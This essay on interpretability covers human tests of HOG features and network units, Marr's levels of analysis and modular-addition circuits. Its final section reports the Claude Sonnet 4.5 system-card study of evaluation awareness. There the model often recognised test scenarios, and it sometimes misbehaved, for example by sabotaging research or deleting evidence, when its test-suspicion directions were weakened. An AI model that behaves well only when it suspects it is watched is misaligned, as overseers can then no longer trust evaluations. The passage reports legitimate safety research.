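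The researchers also replaced the learned units in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and compared the network's performance, as Neel Nanda notes in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. Nanda, an interpretability researcher, calls the study a gold standard but warns that many of its techniques won't work on other networks. For example, the early layers of vision networks often contain rotated copies of the same feature, and language models have no obvious equivalent.

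Of these substitutions, the hand-written circuit gives the most information about what a trained network had learned. A high score with scattering or edge filters shows that a designed part is good enough for the task, but the original network may have solved the task differently, as the random filters demonstrate. The curve study compared the copy with the original unit by unit, so it could have shown that the description was wrong even if the classifications stayed right. Its scope is much smaller, however. Olah estimated in his slides that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units in InceptionV1 quite well, and wrote that no one yet fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

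## Tests of whether people can read designed and learned features

Olah's figure of 3,000 well-understood units was his own team's estimate. A stricter test is to show features to people who had no part in explaining them and count how often they can identify what a feature has detected or predict what it will respond to. Researchers have run such tests on both HOG and neural networks.

### Naming an object from its HOG features

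In *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) computed HOG features for 2,000 windows from photographs, each framing an object. Online workers saw a picture of the features, without the photograph, and chose which of 20 categories the object belonged to. Random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. Three workers judged each window, and all had passed a training course and a qualifying exam.

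Researchers normally display HOG as a diagram of short strokes that show the edge directions in each cell. With this diagram, workers were right 19.1 percent of the time, and doctoral students in computer vision at MIT 23.3 percent. A journal version by Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, gives the scores for every category, including these:

| Object | Diagram, workers | Diagram, students | Reconstructed picture, workers |
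|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30.1% | 37.5% | 67.6% |
| Bicycle | 40.5% | 43.8% | 30.7% |
| Cat | 13.9% | 28.6% | 19.9% |
| Sheep | 4.1% | 0% | 25.3% |
| All 20 categories | 19.1% | 23.3% | 38.3% |

Dalal and Triggs designed HOG to find people, yet workers recognised a person in the diagram less than a third of the time. The students' small lead may be due to chance, because they seem to have given only 15 to 20 answers per category. Their score of 5.9 percent for birds, for example, matches one correct answer in 17.

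The last column comes from a method that turns HOG features back into pictures. No formula can do this exactly, because many photographs share the same features, so Vondrick and colleagues learned the correspondence from about a million image patches. Training produced two dictionaries of about a thousand entries each: U holds patterns of pixels, and V holds the HOG features that go with them. For the features y of a new window, the program looks for the amounts α that

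minimise ‖Vα − y‖² subject to Σ|αᵢ| ≤ λ

and then combines the pixel patterns in the same amounts, which gives the picture Uα. If y is close to 0.8 of entry 12 plus 0.3 of entry 500 in V, the picture is 0.8 of pattern 12 plus 0.3 of pattern 500 in U. The limit λ keeps the description short, as in sparse coding.

Workers were right twice as often with these pictures as with the diagram, so HOG had kept information that the diagram's strokes made hard to see. Some of the detail in the pictures comes from the dictionary, which contains typical pieces of photographs. Another method produced pictures closer to the original pixels (an average correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.64), but workers recognised only 28.2 percent of the objects in them, so the method with the higher pixel accuracy was the worse one for human recognition.

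The pictures also helped explain mistakes. A well-known detector built on HOG had confidently reported a car in a patch of sea water. Nothing in the photograph explained the error, but the picture reconstructed from the patch's features looked like a car. Reconstructions of other confident false alarms also looked like the objects the detector had reported, such as a bus it took for a chair. Vondrick and colleagues blamed the features and thought that more training data or a better classifier would be unlikely to correct these errors.

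To find out how much a better classifier could achieve, they gave its job to people. Workers looked at reconstructed pictures of about 5,000 windows per category, which the detector had rated highly, and 25 workers judged whether each window contained the object. The scores are average precision, where 1 is perfect:

| Object | Detector using HOG | People using HOG pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.58 | 0.78 |
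| Chair | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Car | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Person | 0.79 | 0.69 |

People who saw the original photographs scored 0.96 for chairs, so HOG had discarded much of the information people needed to recognize them. The argument that better classifiers would help little is more convincing for cars than for cats, because people did much better than the detector when both used the same cat features.

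The reconstruction of a photograph of a man in a dark room reveals a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him. An engineer could have foreseen this from block normalisation. But the people who worked with HOG knew exactly how to compute it and still could not reliably read its output or explain its errors.

### Simple classifiers on complicated features

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued more generally against assuming that simple models are easy to understand. He distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation. Its training algorithm is transparent if, for example, we can prove that it will reach a unique solution.

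A linear classifier has a transparent training algorithm whatever its inputs. But it is not simulatable if it has too many inputs, and it is not decomposable if engineers have processed the inputs so heavily that nobody can say what each one means. Linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of a network, which can start from raw or lightly processed data. Lipton concluded that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks.

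HOG only partly fits Lipton's argument. The detector is not simulatable in any useful sense, because few people would work through 3,780 multiplications for every window. But each number has a plain meaning, even though people can understand every number and still fail to recognise the whole. MFCCs fit the argument better, because even the individual coefficients are hard to interpret.

The argument is less persuasive as a defence of networks. A pixel's brightness is easy to understand but explains very little about why a network classifies an image as a dog, and the network's later features are at least as heavily processed as an engineer's. Lipton thought networks had an advantage in explanations that people add after training, such as visualisations of learned features. He also warned that these explanations can be plausible but misleading, so it matters whether they help people make correct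 predictions.

### Predicting what activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict which images activate units in InceptionV1. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either feature visualisations or ordinary photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

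In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82 percent of the time with visualisations and 92 percent with photographs. Without any examples, they were close to chance. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with visualisations. In a second experiment with the same set-up, 23 participants were right 72 percent of the time with visualisations and 91 percent with photographs. Neither experience with neural networks nor the use of units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations made a significant difference.

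Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped people more than the visualisations did. Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how units respond to natural images. That is reasonable, but visualisations are also supposed to separate features that usually occur together. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to, whereas a visualisation might isolate the eye.

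Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested for this advantage in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the unit's activity as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The participants were 323 people online, each of whom saw only one kind of example, and two of the researchers.

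Online participants were right about 67 percent of the time with visualisations, 66 to 67 percent with photographs and other kinds of example, and 60 percent with no examples. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object would have been right 63 percent of the time. The researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. Visualisations therefore added little to what people could guess from the photograph alone. A square of fixed size may cover the relevant part imperfectly and so limit everyone's accuracy, but this would apply equally to every kind of example.

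### Larger and newer networks

Larger networks might be easier to read because they have more units and so less need to store several features in each one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine models using the task with two photographs. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses on 767 units.

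With photographs as examples, people scored around 80 percent for all the models, and none was easier to read than GoogLeNet. People scored slightly lower for the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer. Photographs again helped people more than visualisations did for every model.

These scores came from test photographs that activated a unit as strongly or as weakly as possible. For two of the models, the researchers made the task slightly harder by taking the strongly activating photographs from the 99th percentile of activity instead of the very top, and making a similarly small change at the weak end. Scores dropped sharply when people were given photographs as examples, and nearly to chance when they were given visualisations. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' proof that a unit's extreme responses may reveal little about its other responses. A score of 80 percent on the easier task therefore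 doesn't show that people understand most of what a unit does.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the easy task. They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer. They could apparently rule out the wrong photograph by seeing what the unit did not respond to.

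The correction changes the order of the models. In the 2023 study, people scored 83 percent for the ResNet and 80 percent for the transformer. With the new baselines, the ResNet score is about 23 points above chance and the transformer score about 26. Small differences between models in that study are therefore poor evidence about which model is easier to read.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

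Units that mix several features might explain some of the poor scores, so Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. They selected between 500 and 1,300 features per model by their importance for classifying ImageNet photographs. Participants saw a visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active. In one experiment, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In another, they described the feature in their own words. After quality checks, 13,400 responses from 377 people remained.

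A click scores well if the feature's heatmap is strong at that point. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a lower value than the average. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

If 70 percent of the pixels are below average and the clicked one beats 85 percent of them, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5 whether the feature is active in one small spot or across half the picture, which makes the models easier to compare. The table gives the median pointing score, multiplied by 100, and a measure of how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were:

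| Model | Training | Pointing | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Photographs with labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Photographs with labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Photographs with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Photographs alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Photographs with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Photographs alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The four general-purpose models at the bottom were all harder to read than ViT-B, a model of about the same size. Choosing features by their importance for ImageNet categories may have favoured the models trained with labels. Features active in small, well-defined areas were easier to read. DINOv3's training encourages such features, which may be why it did better than DINOv2.

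People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but agreed with one another least about them. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and accuracy, and concluded that the two are independent. They tested only six models, so this is weak evidence for independence. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.60, so the data also fit a moderate trade-off.

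People can sometimes recognise a feature without being able to describe it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this with a small language model. They looked at five short texts at a time, four of which activated a given autoencoder feature, and tried to pick out the one that did not. Across 56 features they were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and 78 percent of the time when the texts activated the feature most strongly. They scored over 80 percent on about a third of the features and under 30 percent on one in seven. The two researchers were the only human participants, so ordinary readers might do less well. They also did not use a random network for comparison, as Heap and colleagues did.

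### Checking descriptions written by machines

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), researchers usually check a machine-written description of a unit by showing people the inputs that activate the unit most and asking whether the description fits them. This can make a bad description look perfect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs, and a unit responds only to ten of them, all poodles, and equally to each. The description "dog" fits all ten of the top photographs, but it wrongly predicts a response to the other 90 dogs. The correlation between the description and the unit's activity across all 1,000 photographs is only about 0.30.

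Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated this correlation across the whole range of activity. They picked 100 random units from a late layer of each of two vision models and used five methods to describe each unit. For each description, two online workers marked which of 90 photographs contained the thing described. Based on these ratings, the best method had an average correlation of 0.18 for one model and 0.15 for the other. Adding guesses from a model that matches images with text raised these averages to 0.21 and 0.24.

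Methods that used large language models did no better overall than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because the language-model methods use only the strongest responses and produce descriptions that are too specific.

Workers' mistakes also lower the correlations, especially for things that are rare. At the error rate of about 13 percent, one worker in the dog example would correctly mark about 87 of the 100 dogs but would also mark about 117 of the 900 other photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this problem by combining ratings, but did not remove it. Even allowing for these errors, a short phrase captured only a small part of what most of these units did.

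Because human tests are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use language models in place of people. Paulo and Belrose found that Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the intruder task had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their own. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted when 30 autoencoder features of a language model would be active, and 97.3 percent of their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini. The features' scores from people and from the model correlated less closely, at 0.74. These figures are good evidence that a model can replace a person on a narrow task, but people and GPT-5-mini can agree and both be wrong about a feature.

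### The missing comparison between HOG and networks

These scores don't show whether HOG or a network is easier to read, because workers chose among 20 categories in the HOG test and between two photographs in most of the tests on units. The HOG test also used all the features for a window, whereas the others examined one feature at a time.

HOG would probably do very well in a test of single features. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate which of two photographs has more near-vertical edge in a given cell, and could easily see the difference in clear cases. The opposite experiment would reconstruct pictures from all the activity in a network layer and ask workers to name the object. Vondrick and colleagues took the first step by applying their dictionary method to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. The pictures were blurry but had roughly the right shapes and colours. However,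 the researchers tested people only on pictures reconstructed from HOG.

*HOGgles* also went further than the network studies in relating what people saw to a system's performance. Across the 20 categories, workers' success with the reconstructed pictures had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the accuracy of leading object detectors. In the network studies, people predicted the activity of single units or autoencoder features, which someone could do perfectly without knowing when the network will mistake one object for another.

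## Marr's levels of analysis as a standard for explaining networks

The people in those tests only had to say what a unit or feature responds to. David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that an explanation of a visual system needs much more. Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT, studied both human and machine vision. He argued that anyone who wants to understand a machine that processes information has to explain it at three levels.

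### The cash register

His example is a supermarket cash register. The first level, which he called computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds prices because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two separate piles should change the total. Returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions don't strictly define addition, although Marr wrote that they do, since adding hours on a clock face also satisfies all four. They do explain why the register adds prices instead of multiplying them, and a person can work this out without opening the machine.

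The second level covers how the machine represents numbers and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it uses to add them. A cash register typically uses decimal numbers and adds them column by column, carrying when a column exceeds 9. If it used Roman numerals, where 37 is XXXVII, it would need a different algorithm. The third level is the physical device that carries out the algorithm. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a register made of wires and transistors.

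Marr thought the first level mattered most, because the problem shapes a computation more than the hardware does. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Marr wrote that it was equally pointless to explain the fast Fourier transform by the transistors of the IBM computer running it.

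Marr also complained that artificial intelligence researchers had for far too long treated a program that performs a task as a theory of the task, and that often they could find out whether the program would handle a particular case only by running it. People now say this about neural networks, but Marr was writing about hand-designed programs.

### An edge detector explained at three levels

Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, applied this standard to the first step of vision. They began by arguing that a visual system should look for changes in brightness because these usually have a physical cause, such as the border of a shadow, a bend in a surface, one object in front of another or a change of colour. Describing the changes is therefore a good start towards describing the surfaces.

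Brightness changes over both short and long distances, so the program first makes several copies of the image, each blurred by a different amount. The blur should pass only a limited range of frequencies, so that each copy contains changes of roughly one size. Each output should also depend only on nearby pixels, because the physical causes of the changes, such as scratches, creases and contours, are local. Improving one of these properties worsens the other, and the bell-shaped Gaussian curve gives the best possible compromise.

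The program then looks for the places where brightness changes fastest. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8. The steps between neighbours are 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, and the differences between those steps are 1, 3, −3, −1. They cross zero between 3 and −3, exactly where the largest step is. In a picture, edges can run in any direction, which would seem to require several filters. The Laplacian, which adds the second derivatives across and down the image, is the only second-derivative operator that treats every direction alike. One filter is therefore enough, provided that brightness varies evenly along the edge:

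∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) · (1 − r²/2σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the centre and σ is the amount of blur. The filter is nearly the same as the difference of Gaussians that Babaiee and colleagues found in ConvNeXt V2. If zero crossings appear in the same place at neighbouring amounts of blur, the program reports a physical edge.

For the third level, Marr and Hildreth proposed that cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, carry the output of this filter. Some cells would signal its positive part and others its negative part. A zero crossing lies between two active cells, one of each kind, so a cell in the cortex could detect it by firing only when both are active. A row of such pairs would give the edge's orientation.

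The proposal about cells is the least secure part, and Marr and Hildreth called it incomplete, but the reasons for looking for brightness changes don't depend on it. The procedure is also flawed because zero crossings can occur in places that are hard to associate with an edge, as *Zero Crossing Detector*, a University of Edinburgh reference page, points out. In the row of brightness values 0, 3, 4, 7, the steps are 3, 1 and 3, and the differences between them are −2 and 2, so the zero crossing marks the smallest step. Because the theory is explicit, anyone can find this failure without running the program.

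### Problems that may have no clean theory

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recognized that some problems might not allow this kind of explanation and distinguished two types of theory. A Type 1 theory gives a clean account of what to compute and why, as for the Fourier transform. A problem has only a Type 2 theory if it is solved by many processes acting simultaneously, whose interaction is "its own simplest description". He added in a footnote that there is a spectrum between the two.

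Marr's example of Type 2 was predicting how a protein, a chain of amino acids, folds into its final shape. Many forces act on the chain, and any of them may be decisive at some moment, so a theory that leaves some out will probably fail. In 1977 the most promising method was to simulate the whole process in detail. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. It uses a neural network trained on known structures and the sequences of related proteins, and does not simulate folding. Marr did not foresee that people could predict the final shape without following the process. But he was right to doubt that a simplified theory would be enough, since the predictions come from a large trained network instead.

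Marr thought the only virtue of Type 2 programs might be that they work, and most programs of the 1970s did not work well. Modern networks do, so they meet his standard for programs without a theory. He also warned that failing to find a clean theory doesn't prove that none exists. A large program may hide the important decisions among many minor ones.

### Filters, circuits and the missing reason

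Known purpose belongs to Marr's first level, computational theory, and readable content belongs to his second, representation and algorithm. Predictable behaviour has no level of its own, but the zero-crossing example shows that it can follow from a clear account of purpose and content.

A picture of a filter shows part of a network's representation, and it can mislead. Marr and Hildreth objected to calling cells with bar-shaped filters bar detectors, because such a cell responds more strongly to a bright edge than to a dim bar. A circuit also shows the procedure that computes the representation. Researchers understood InceptionV1's curve detectors well enough to write replacements by hand, but this doesn't explain why a network should need curve detectors to recognise a thousand kinds of object. Sparse coding does offer a reason why first-layer filters respond to edges, which is that edges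 give a short description of a photograph.

Researchers disagree about which level circuits belong to. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put circuits and sparse autoencoders at the level of physical implementation, alongside recordings from neurons. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also places mechanistic interpretability there. This is odd by the standard of Marr's cash register example, because the hardware is the chip, and a network computes essentially the same thing on any suitable chip.

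Marr's levels are kinds of explanation, not parts of a machine, so one set of weights can have a correct description at each level. This holds even though training sets the weights and the procedure at once, which leads some people to conclude that the levels blur together in networks. Marr did not always use three levels. Marr's *Representing Visual Information* describes two, and *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) lists four. The extra level, between algorithm and hardware, covers the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm, and the weights of a circuit fit there well.

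The level of an explanation is also different from its scale, though the two are easy to confuse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how the field moved from single units to circuits and then to the geometry of activity across many units. A description of ten thousand units covers more of the network than a description of one, but it may still not explain why the computation suits the task.

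### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition, or clock arithmetic, is one of the few tasks for which researchers can say something at each of Marr's levels. Given two numbers a and b and a modulus n, the network has to find the remainder when a + b is divided by n. This completely specifies what the network should compute, which nobody can do for recognising dogs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums with a modulus of 113. It memorised these first, and learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training examples. Nanda and colleagues found that it places the numbers on circles and scores each possible answer c by roughly

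Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where αₖ is the weight of each wave and k takes only five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, while at wrong answers the waves tend to cancel. The formula explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, and removing all the others improved it slightly. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found such circles.

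Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks with the same circles can use them in different ways. In the procedure they called the Clock, the network adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. In the Pizza, it finds the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 7 + 7 all make 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can get the answer from the line. But 4 + 10 also makes 2, and since 4 and 10 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where the lines for all the answers meet. The strength of the signal is |cos(π(a − b)/12)|, which is 1 for 1 + 1 and 0 for 4 + 10.

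Networks compensate by using several circles, with different pairs of numbers opposite each other on each circle. When Zhong and colleagues limited a Pizza network with a modulus of 59 to one of its circles, it got 32.8 percent of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

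If small changes in design lead to different procedures even for addition, explaining one network may reveal little about the next. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that Clock and Pizza networks use different procedures. They examined all the first-layer units with the same frequency together, instead of one by one. They found that both kinds of network, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published, formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

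### One algorithm above the circuits

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed one description for all these circuits. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a person replace one large modular sum with several small ones. To add 7 and 11 with a modulus of 15, use its factors, 3 and 5:

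1. With a modulus of 3, the sum is 0, so the answer must be 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12.
2. With a modulus of 5, the sum is 3, so the answer must be 3, 8 or 13.
3. Only 3 is on both lists, and 18 − 15 is indeed 3.

This does not work for a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate lists. For example, 9 + 7 with a modulus of 13 is 3. Units with frequency 5 give each candidate c the score cos(2π · 5(c − 16)/13). The score is 1 for the correct answer and 0.89 for 8 and 11, so these units narrow the choice but don't determine the answer. Units with frequency 1 give 1 to the correct answer and 0.89 to 2 and 4. When the network adds the two scores, 3 gets 2.00 and the highest-scoring wrong answers get 0.69.

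A real unit's output is noisier than a clean cosine. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains that the units of one frequency peak at positions spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel, rather like in a majority vote.

McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, if the modulus is 113, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer leads every other by more than 0.4. For a modulus ten times as large, six frequencies are enough for a lead of 0.6. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. The number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks preferred frequencies that divide it.

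McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a solution at Marr's computational level. An algorithm would normally belong to Marr's second level, but his summary of the first level includes "the logic of the strategy". The remainder theorem supplies that logic by explaining why several partial clues are enough to identify one answer.

The agreement depends on leaving out detail. Any unit with a wave-shaped response fits their definition of an approximate list, and any two correct procedures look alike if described abstractly enough. The description still has content, because it makes predictions about the number of frequencies. But it omits the Pizza's trouble with opposite pairs, which someone would need to know about to predict a small network's mistakes. Marr wrote that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways, and he used such failures to rule out his own first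 theory of how people see depth.

"Why" can also mean why training produced this procedure. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover waves just because they can solve the task, and looks for the cause in the statistics of the training examples. This question doesn't arise for Marr's cash register, because an engineer chose its algorithm.

The best evidence for starting with a theory of the task comes from networks that multiply with a modulus. They seemed to use all frequencies at once, which looked like a much less readable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the method of analysis. With a modulus of 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, so multiplying numbers becomes adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by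 7. When the analysis represented each number by its exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding the exponents. Researchers who did not know this mathematics could have inspected the weights for a long time without recognizing the addition.

### The levels as a research programme

Several groups want interpretability researchers to adopt levels like Marr's. In 2024 Martina Vilas, Federico Adolfi and colleagues proposed a framework drawn from cognitive neuroscience. McCracken and colleagues summarise two of its principles, which are to look for what stays the same across levels and to let findings at one level constrain explanations at another. Zhonghao He and colleagues argued in the same year for studying networks at several levels, with different tools for each. Adam Davies and Ashkan Khakzar separated what a network represents from the operations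 it performs on those representations, both of which Marr put on his second level.

Ku and colleagues also recommend using the first level, because people choose a language model's training objective and therefore understand it. These models learn to predict the next word or piece of a word. From this, Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted, without examining any units, that the models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent if it was 29. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may not make this mistake.

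A training objective probably does not amount to a computational theory, though. Marr remarked in 1977 that "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess but hardly describes the problem. The objective "give each photograph the label a person would give it" has the same weakness, because it does not specify which properties of photographs make the task possible.

In 2025 Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi set out different conditions for explanations in mechanistic interpretability. An explanation should be about the model itself, describe real causes inside it step by step, and make claims that experiments could refute. Nanda and colleagues' account of addition meets these conditions without any theorem about remainders. Marr would also require it to explain why the procedure gives the right answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field depends on "explanatory optimism", their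 term for the conjecture that people can understand the explanations networks contain.

### The microprocessor and the hundred lines of code

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience methods on a system people already understood, the microprocessor that ran games such as Donkey Kong on early home computers. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors and removed them one at a time. Some removals stopped one game and left the others running. The transistors involved were general-purpose parts that only that game happened to need, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The methods revealed plenty of structure in the data but not how the chip processes information.

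Bau and colleagues' ski-resort experiment was similar, except that they also knew what some of the removed units responded to. Even so, a list of important units and their labels does not describe the procedure the network follows.

Jonas and Kording had complete access to their simulated chip, and that was not enough to explain it. This weakens the common reply that interpretability researchers can record every unit and change any weight, whereas neuroscientists have only a small sample of cells. The work on addition is a better reply. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies instead of single units, a choice based on their hypothesis about the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) discusses causal abstraction, a general form of such tests that matches a network to a simpler model that people can read. A researcher could, for example,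 change the activity that represents a = 4 into the activity for a = 5 and check that the answer rises by 1. However, comparing explanations across networks in this way first requires a full interpretation of each network.

In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Kording concluded that the code for a network is far easier to understand than the trained network. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but after training, what it has learned about objects is spread over millions of weights. They suspected that learning in the brain is likewise easier to understand than its results. If they are right, the weights may have no compact description, which would put object recognition close to Marr's Type 2.

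The hundred lines of code would not satisfy most of the people who called networks opaque, because the same code can produce a network that recognises sofas from every angle or one that does not, depending on the training photographs. Parts of a trained network, such as the curve detectors, can also have short descriptions, and these need not match the mechanism exactly. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that an account in terms of symbols and rules can be right about the problem people solve, even if the mechanism is closer to a neural network and only approximates those rules.

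The multiplication networks seemed to lack a simple description until someone used the right mathematics, which is a reason not to give up too early on other networks. But mathematicians had worked out that theory long before anyone trained the networks, and there is no comparable theory for recognizing dogs or sofas. Marr suspected that separating an object from its background was several problems, and that solving them takes many separate facts about images, which researchers would "just" have to "sort out one by one". If object recognition is similar, some parts of a vision network may have a theory as short as the one for edges, while researchers can only list what other parts do.

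## Interpretability in the examination of current models

A company deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to predict how the model will behave in use, and above all when it will do harm. It can't wait for a theory of what the model computes. Most of these models are now language models, which write text, run programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies publish a report called a system card with a major release, and some recent cards include interpretability work as well as tests of behaviour.

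### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes one such investigation. Anthropic gave the model 100 artificial scenarios in which it could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model never did, but more than 80 percent of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether it would behave as well if it didn't suspect a test.

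To find what training had changed, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on one middle layer and compared the activity of its features in an early version of the model and in the final one. Several of the features whose activity had increased most on tests of misbehaviour responded to fake, fictional or machine-generated text. For the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks about testing could not explain the increase.

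They then weakened these and similar directions while the model worked. If h is the layer's activity and v is the direction, they replaced

h → h − αv

at every word or piece of a word, where α sets the strength. Ten directions came from the autoencoder. Four came from a simpler method, which takes the activity for a sentence such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracts the activity for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

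Weakening any of the fourteen directions made the model mention testing less often. Weakening some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 or 9 percent of the scenarios. Weakening ten random features equally strongly produced no misbehaviour, so the disturbance alone does not explain the effect. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, and in scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. Even with the directions weakened, the model did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of the original scenarios and over 40 percent of the research ones.

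Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, and that its tests might therefore underrate the risk in ordinary use. The model's remarks had already raised this suspicion. Another experiment needed only the scores that two versions of the model give to each possible next word, and exaggerated the difference between them:

s = s_new + α(s_new − s_old)

With α = 1, a word that scores 2 in the old version and 3 in the new one scores 4 in the exaggerated model. That model mentioned testing more often and earlier than the real one, including in a scenario where the real model had not mentioned it. But this could not show whether suspecting a test affected the model's actions. To find out, researchers had to change the suspicion without changing the scenario, which they did by editing the model's internal activity. The other option is to write scenarios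 that the model doesn't recognise as tests, and Anthropic also called for more realistic scenarios.

The features were much less useful for predicting behaviour. Anthropic ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each scenario and tried to tell good runs from bad ones by the activity of four features. The predictions were better than chance, but the features explained little of the variation. The researchers also chose the steering strengths by trial and error, and could not rule out that weakening a direction had simply made the model reason less well.

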